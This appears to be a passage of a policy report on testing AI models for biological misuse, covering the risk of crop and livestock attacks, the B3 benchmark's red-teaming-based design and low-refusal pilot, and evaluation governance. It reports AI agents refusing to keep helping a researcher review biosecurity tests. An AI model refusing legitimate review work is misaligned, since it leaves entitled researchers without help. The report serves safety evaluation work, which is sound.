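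The example partly supports the other side. A $20 billion farm loss, if it counts as property damage, is 20 times California's $1 billion threshold. It is also a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that could reasonably count as "hundreds of billions" for OpenAI. A company could therefore have a legal reason to examine this scenario even if it fell outside the company's own definition of severe harm.

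### Assumptions that change the ranking

The table changes one part of the example at a time. Except where noted, AI raises the chance of each attack by a tenth.

| Assumption | AI adds to epidemic loss, per year | AI adds to farm loss, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1 billion | $20 million |
| AI makes the farm attack six times as likely | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The epidemic kills 100,000 people | $10 million | $20 million |
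| Safeguards remove 99% of the added epidemic risk and none of the added farm risk | $10 million | $20 million |
| The farm attack also causes 100,000 deaths from hunger | $1 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Only a quarter of the farm loss is a net loss to the country | $1 billion | $5 million |

The death toll of the epidemic is the easiest assumption to question. If both risks rise by a tenth, the farm risk overtakes the epidemic risk when the toll is below 200,000. Righetti's historical average is about 300,000 deaths per epidemic, far closer to that point than to 10 million. But he thinks a deliberate epidemic is more likely than the example assumes, at 0.15% a year even without further help from AI. In his main AI scenario, the extra deaths are valued at about $100 billion a year, while the farm attack would cost only $20 billion a year even if it happened every year. However, his result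 depends on a large effect in the laboratory, which the 2025 trial did not find.

The hunger row is the most important one for people who worry about crops. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of a failed harvest that led to 100,000 deaths would give 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the epidemic. Most outbreaks on farms would cause far fewer deaths. But a disease of a staple crop might cause that many in a country that could not afford imports, so a single average for "agriculture" would hide the scenario that matters most.

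Safeguards can also reverse the ranking of risks, and this may be the most realistic reason to look beyond epidemics. Companies have spent years building protections around human disease. If those protections work but don't cover farms, the largest remaining risk could be one that was much smaller before the safeguards. The 99% in the table is not an estimate of how much risk safeguards remove. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous prompts does not remove 99% of the risk, because an attacker can rephrase a question or use another model.

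Other corrections favour the narrow focus. Britain's net national loss in 2001, for example, was at most a quarter of the gross figure. The 1-in-100 chance is also a high estimate. If natural disease accounted for nine-tenths of it, the chance of a deliberate attack would be 1 in 1,000. To add $1 billion a year, AI would then have to make such an attack 51 times as likely. The historical record gives little reason to choose a higher figure.

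The size of AI's effect is also hard to estimate. For a typical laboratory task in the Active Site trial, the estimated success rate with AI was between 0.74 and 2.62 times the rate without it. If that range applied directly to the chance of an epidemic, AI could be doing anything from reducing the expected loss in the example by $2.6 billion a year to increasing it by $16.2 billion. It doesn't apply directly, because success at a laboratory task is only one step towards an attack. But the uncertainty in this illustration is far larger than the entire farm risk, which is why some researchers would rather improve the measurement of human epidemic risk than add farm scenarios.

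To settle the disagreement, researchers would need the same kind of number for farms. A written trial could compare how well people handle an agricultural scenario with and without an AI model, using both specialists and novices. If the two groups did equally well, the case for further tests would be much weaker. If AI improved the work several times over, the sixfold rise would seem more plausible. Neither result would show how many people want to attack farms, but this matters less for estimating the proportional rise in risk. If AI makes each attempt 10% more likely to succeed and the number of attempts stays the same, the risk rises by 10% regardless of how many attempts there are. Researchers would still need the number of attempts to estimate the loss in dollars.

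### Why a cheap test of a smaller risk can be worthwhile

A company that accepts the original ranking may still have good reason to test the farm risk, because the value of a test depends on both the size of the danger and how likely the result is to change what the company does.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of questions on animal and plant disease costs $500,000 to write and run. The company thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance that its model doubles the farm risk, adding $200 million a year, and otherwise adds nothing. The test would detect the problem half the time, and safeguards would then remove half of the added risk.

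Yearly benefit = 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $200 million = $2.5 million

The test would return five times its cost in the first year, although the company believed all along that the model was probably harmless. If the company had already decided to apply its safeguards to human disease, another virology test might return less, even though it concerns a much larger risk. That reasoning would not apply to a virology test that could show whether a model had reached the next threshold.

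False alarms reduce the test's benefit. Suppose the test gives a false alarm for one in ten harmless models, and the company responds by blocking questions from vets and plant breeders. The chance of unnecessary restrictions is then 9.5%. In this example, the test would do more harm than good only if those restrictions cost agricultural research more than about $21 million a year. A company could lower the cost by checking a worrying result with a second test before changing its filters.

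Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may commit a government or company to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A cheap test is useful here because it produces evidence without committing the company to a new safeguard. However, the company would pay the $500,000, while most of the $2.5 million would go to farmers and shoppers, so a test that is worthwhile for a country may still look like a poor investment to the company.

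## How AI researchers and biologists could design scenarios together

A company that agreed to pay for a test on crop or livestock disease would still need people who could write it. Its AI researchers know how to question a model and grade the answers, but probably not how long a sick herd goes unnoticed or what a failed harvest does to food prices. Vets and plant pathologists know those things but may never have tested an AI model. Several groups have proposed ways for AI researchers and biologists to work together, and one team has built a biological benchmark by analysing the threat before writing the questions.

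### What each side lacks

AI researchers mostly know how models behave. They know that a model may be able to answer a question it refuses, that changing a question's format can shift a score by many points, and that a model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. AI companies also see what their users ask. But Hersman and Nelson suspect that some companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified intelligence.

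Biologists know more than AI researchers about what happens after a model answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports the views of more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government, who met in Washington in June 2025. They noted that biological data are uncertain, that results vary between places and environments, and that much laboratory skill comes only with practice. These factors make it hard to measure how much AI adds.

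The federation also describes BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities. It often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, which undermined trust in it. Designers of AI tests could make a similar mistake if nobody on the team knows what a normal year on a farm or in a forest looks like. They might, for instance, treat losses that growers see every season as signs of a serious attack.

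OpenAI has a formal reason to involve experts from outside virology. Stelling and colleagues quote a rule in its framework that it tracks a category of harm only if someone can identify a causal pathway from advanced AI to severe harm. Few virologists could trace such a pathway through a country's grain trade, so a type of harm might go untracked because nobody with the right training has looked for the pathway. In the same framework, OpenAI promises to work with external experts on risks it does not yet know how to measure.

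### A benchmark that starts from the threat

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, or B3, is probably the best-documented attempt to write a test in this order. Two research firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, built it and described it in three papers in December 2025.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems the team saw in earlier benchmarks. Long lists of unconnected questions can mislead, because a model might fail three-quarters of them and still answer the quarter that together explain how to carry out one dangerous task. Earlier benchmarks also took little account of how much attackers differ in skill and left out the parts of an attack that aren't biology, such as avoiding the police.

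A single total score can hide differences between models that matter for risk. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One model answers four questions correctly in every group and scores 40. Another answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the other five, and scores 50. The second model scores higher, but nobody can tell which is more dangerous without knowing what each group measures.

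The team therefore first outlined how a bacterial attack might develop, from the decision to use a biological weapon to the effort to escape detection. They then added more detail in stages.

| Stage | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outline of the threat | Research team and ten specialists | 9 categories with 27 parts |
| Tasks an attacker would face | The same ten specialists | 117 tasks |
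| Questions an attacker might have | Seven specialists and eight non-specialists | 2,991 questions, cut to 1,361 |
| Test items | Contributors to three separate methods | Over 7,000 candidates, cut to 1,010 |
| Pilot | 15 specialist graders | 942 graded answers |

The ten specialists marked each task as essential or merely helpful and estimated how much an AI model might assist with it. At least three people then wrote questions for every task, and five wrote them for the tasks where the specialists expected AI to matter most. The non-specialists were graduate students or people of similar ability with little biological training. The team wanted them because a poorly trained attacker would ask different questions than a microbiologist would.

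The second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* by Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), describes how to turn questions into test items. The team collected candidates from a web-based writing exercise, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. It then removed duplicates and looked for items that people would have trouble answering with ordinary search tools, since these could reveal uplift.

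For the pilot in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the items to one open model. They do not name it because it refused so few prompts, only 8.1%, that publicity might help an attacker. The team had taken steps to reduce refusals, so even a safe model would have refused less than usual. They discarded nonsensical answers, including a few that confused the name of a bacterium with Brussels sprouts.

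Fifteen specialists graded the rest. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, and others knew about biodefence or how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each graded roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely a user was to accept each one.

The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but 4.8 for completeness. They averaged 3.4 for danger, where 10 is worst. About 10% crossed a cautious warning level on accuracy, completeness and danger together, and 1% crossed a laxer one. The team graded the model B+ overall on the cautious standard and A- on the laxer one, and concluded that it posed a relatively low risk.

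The pilot's method is more convincing than its grades. On a broader measure, which counts an answer if it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete, Ackerman and colleagues report that 47.6% of answers crossed the cautious level overall, but more than 75% did in each of the nine categories. These figures cannot both be right. If the column labels in the paper's table for converting percentages to letters are correct, the grade on that measure should also be an F, not the C the team gave. The pilot had no comparison group either. The team inferred uplift from how hard the prompts were to answer by ordinary search, so the result cannot show that anyone did better with the model.

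B3 could in principle cover farms. Bacteria cause disease in livestock and crops as well as people, and the outline begins with the attacker's goal, giving disruption as an example alongside casualties. But the specialists who wrote the outline would have decided how much attention farms got. Ackerman and colleagues published a sample of the specialists' current and former employers, which includes the White House science office, the FBI, the National Intelligence Council, a medical school, a school of public health and an institute of microbiology and infection, but no veterinary school, agricultural college or ecology department. The list is incomplete, and one of the ten specialists may have been a vet, but it suggests where the team looked for expertise.

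The same stages would probably work for other threats if different people took part in the first stage. The team expects to extend the approach to viruses and other organisms, and built the outline so that people can revise one part without redoing the rest.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets out principles for testing AI agents, likewise recommends tasks that match the steps of a pathway to harm. It also recommends basing threat models on both past bioterrorist attempts and what new technology may allow. A team following this advice would still need people who know about natural outbreaks and laboratory mistakes, because past attempts show little about attacks on farms, which have been rare, and nothing about accidents.

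### What the public proposals ask for

Most proposals for joint work concern who should share information and who should run the tests. Besides proposing partnerships of security-cleared staff, Hersman and Nelson ask for a "broader categorization of risks, informed by experts", but they don't say which fields those experts should come from.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting were more worried about speed. One pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and had tested models built in 2022. Several participants wanted steady funding for better measurement and organised collaboration between AI developers, biosecurity experts and others. They also suggested publishing findings but sharing sensitive details through protected channels. The federation's options for policymakers include a standing government programme of rapid testing, which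 would need enough biological expertise to fill gaps on both sides.

The Belfer Center recommends legally required biosecurity evaluations before companies release high-risk AI systems, followed by monitoring for misuse and incident reporting. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, would set the standards. Companies that accepted independent audits and thorough red-teaming could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits.

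CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead the testing of biological design tools with help from TRAINS, a taskforce of several government agencies. Whoever wrote CAISI's standards would then largely decide whether American tests covered threats to farms. Because TRAINS already exists, it could consult the agriculture department without the government creating a new body.

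The EU AI Act already requires companies to assess biological risks but gives them considerable freedom in how they do it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October, describes how the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, has trouble comparing their results because they use different methods, baselines and formats. Companies have mostly tested ordinary public releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities that the public does not get. The office also sees little of how a company responds when it finds a problem.

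GovAI makes nine recommendations, including that companies report uplift in a standard format, link each capability threshold to a named response, and report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse. Reporting on safeguards needs further work, since GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Some of the October recommendations also depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code of Practice. The office's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

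A standard format would make uplift results from different companies easier to compare. It could also make the current scope of testing harder to change if the form had a field for help given to novices but none for accidents or the type of victim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) already offers sample wording for companies to name the threat model behind each test, and a form could require them to name it.

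The Code gives companies a place to start. They review its broad types of risk before turning to the four it singles out, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A sample policy based on the Code, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), lists non-human welfare among the examples to review at that first step. The AI Office could ask who judged those examples and what they concluded, which would show whether a company had consulted a vet or an ecologist.

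These reports will cover only models subject to the rules. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, found the Act ambiguous about biological AI tools such as ESM3. They think it would be good for the developers of such tools to have the same duties as the makers of the largest chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that the technical definitions in the Commission's later guidelines contradict the Act's concern about biological models.

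The AI Office has also commissioned work that comes close to joint scenario design. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces a three-year project in which outside organisations will hold workshops with the office, produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and then fit evaluations to them. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the consortium. The other members are SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, the evaluation firm Equistamp and Nemesys Insights, which helped to build B3. SecureBio (2026) says it will write new evaluations where current ones leave gaps in coverage of biological threat scenarios. If the workshops identified livestock or crop disease as a gap, the contract would make the consortium responsible for filling it.

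### Who is missing

None of these proposals gives veterinarians, plant pathologists or ecologists a specific part in choosing what to test.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Animal, plant or ecology specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman and Nelson | Governments, technology firms and third parties | Not mentioned |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI developers, biosecurity experts and "other stakeholders" | Not mentioned |
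| Belfer Center | A federal standards body and AI developers | Agriculture agencies, but only for tracing the source of an outbreak |
| GovAI | AI developers and the EU AI Office | Not mentioned |
| *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* | The AI Office and six organisations | None among the six |

The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. "Biosecurity expert" is a broad label that could include a veterinarian, and the Belfer Center consulted many specialists whom it does not list. The proposals would not exclude an agriculture ministry either.

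Still, some of the same organisations include agriculture when they discuss detecting disease. The Belfer Center wants health, agriculture, intelligence and police agencies to share data about where an outbreak came from. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense hopes that AI will spot unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records, which the country now keeps in separate systems. Both expect people who work on farm disease to help once an outbreak has begun. It would be a small step to also ask these people, before an outbreak, what an AI model should be tested for.

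### A review before anyone writes a test

Such specialists would be most useful at the start, when a company chooses its scenarios. Other projects have separated this step from the rest. A committee wrote three scenarios to guide the discussions in the National Academies' *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology* (2026), and the B3 team finished its outline before it wrote any questions.

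A review could start from a short description of who or what might be harmed, who might cause the harm, whether they would mean to, and in general terms how an AI model might contribute. The description would contain no methods. A vet, a plant pathologist, an ecologist and a laboratory safety officer would read it alongside the virologists and public health specialists whom companies already consult. Officials from agriculture or environment agencies could join them, and an intelligence analyst could advise on whether anyone is likely to attempt an attack.

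Working separately, the reviewers would first write down whether the scenario is realistic, how much damage it could do, how long recovery would take and how sure they are. They would then compare answers and discuss the differences, much as Sabra and colleagues did in their Delphi study. Some differences over ecological harm would be about values, and the panel could record them as such instead of averaging them.

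B3's method of discarding outlying scores would be a poor choice for a panel with mixed expertise. In the pilot, Ackerman and colleagues discarded any score too far from the median for that answer, which changed the medians by less than 2%. This is a reasonable way to remove careless scores when the graders have similar knowledge. But on a panel of five virologists and one ecologist, the score furthest from the median may well be the ecologist's, and it could be the only informed one.

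AI researchers would take over once the panel had judged scope and severity. They would estimate whether a model could make much difference to the scenario and whether an existing test measures the skills involved. The company might then rely on the existing test, commission a new test or set the scenario aside. If it published a summary of its reasons, including for the scenarios it set aside, outsiders could tell deliberate decisions from oversights.

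A smaller, vetted group would write any new test. The first panel should see a description of it afterwards, because a scenario can become narrower as people turn it into tasks. For example, a scenario about a region's food supply could easily end up as a set of questions about laboratory technique.

Specialists can be wrong too. Britain's agriculture ministry had its own vets in 2001 and still prepared for no more than ten infected premises at a time. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in B3. As far as they know, nobody involved had ever planned a biological attack, so everyone was reasoning from past cases, and a motivated attacker might think of something they had missed. This is less of a problem for accidents and natural outbreaks, because vets and laboratory safety officers have dealt with those themselves.

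### Sharing information without spreading it

The B3 team thought its ordered list of 117 tasks might serve as a blueprint for an attack, so it restricts the list to vetted users. It also withheld the details of four of the nine categories from its public outline. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking how much of the benchmark concerns animals or plants.

Ackerman and colleagues offer the full outline on request to people with "an established track record of AI safety work". Read literally, that excludes a plant pathologist who has handled dangerous organisms responsibly for thirty years but never published anything about AI. The rule would be better if it also recognised biological credentials, because biologists are best placed to notice what is missing.

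A panel that reviews scenarios early, judging only their scope and severity, has little need for hazardous detail. It also has little need for security clearance, except when scenarios involve states or terrorist groups. Hersman and Nelson admit that the partnerships they want would require more innovation than anyone has yet attempted, so it would help if work on farm and accident scenarios could proceed before those partnerships exist.

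### Time, money and interests

In the B3 pilot, fifteen specialists each graded 200 to 400 answers, a total of 3,000 to 6,000 assessments for one model and one type of organism. Ackerman and colleagues say this takes far fewer resources than red-teaming but longer than a multiple-choice test, which a computer can mark. A company that releases several models a year would find it hard to repeat this grading for each one.

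Reviewing the scenarios should be cheaper, partly because it would not have to be repeated for every model. The B3 team asked its specialists for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. Judgements about how much damage a cattle disease can do should stay valid about as long, but estimates of what AI adds would go out of date much sooner.

Governments also have trouble keeping people who can do this work. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp and has advised the EU and Britain, told Axios in *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) that British officials had several times left for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. Canal recommends starting with specific threat scenarios, using historical data, and then measuring how much AI adds. This advice fits the B3 approach well, but EquiStamp is part of the European consortium and earns money from evaluations.

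Similar overlaps are common. SecureBio will supply the Commission with its own Virology Capabilities Test and look for gaps in existing coverage. It also tests OpenAI's models before release. GovAI advises on how companies should report to the AI Office and is a subcontractor on threat models for the same office. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the Federation of American Scientists meeting and supplied one of its background papers. The AI industry's safety fund paid for B3.

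No one has shown that any of these interests distorted a result, and some overlap is unavoidable in a field with so few specialists. The larger risk is that a handful of organisations all overlook the same threats. Axios reports that the European approach relies on several independent checks as well as companies' own assessments, but even five checks by virologists would be unlikely to reveal a gap in the coverage of plant disease. Agricultural universities would bring different knowledge, but they would also have their own interests, since many depend on public money for farm biosecurity.

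### When the safeguards block the reviewers

AI models may refuse to work with reviewers, as Turner found when he asked AI agents to check his review of biosecurity tests. The checking went well at first, but then the agents began refusing. He blames the subject matter, which included red-teaming, safeguards and ways around DNA screening. He reread the paper himself and warned that he might have missed mistakes.

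Nobody has measured how often this happens to reviewers. The Belfer Center team used several models, including versions of GPT and Claude, for preliminary research and organisation, and did not report this difficulty. Policy recommendations may set off fewer filters than a technical review. The people who wrote and checked the test might therefore have much more trouble than a panel that discussed only the scale of a harm.

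The obvious remedy is for a company to enrol its reviewers in a trusted access programme before they start. The company would have to decide whether to admit a crop scientist or a wildlife ecologist on the same terms as a virologist. It would also have to consider what a vetted person could do with the extra abilities this access provides, which is why GovAI lists evaluating these programmes as its first priority.

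Reviewers also need time with a model before the public gets it. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. SecureBio calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's choice rather than on a lasting system for testing models and preparing defences before release.
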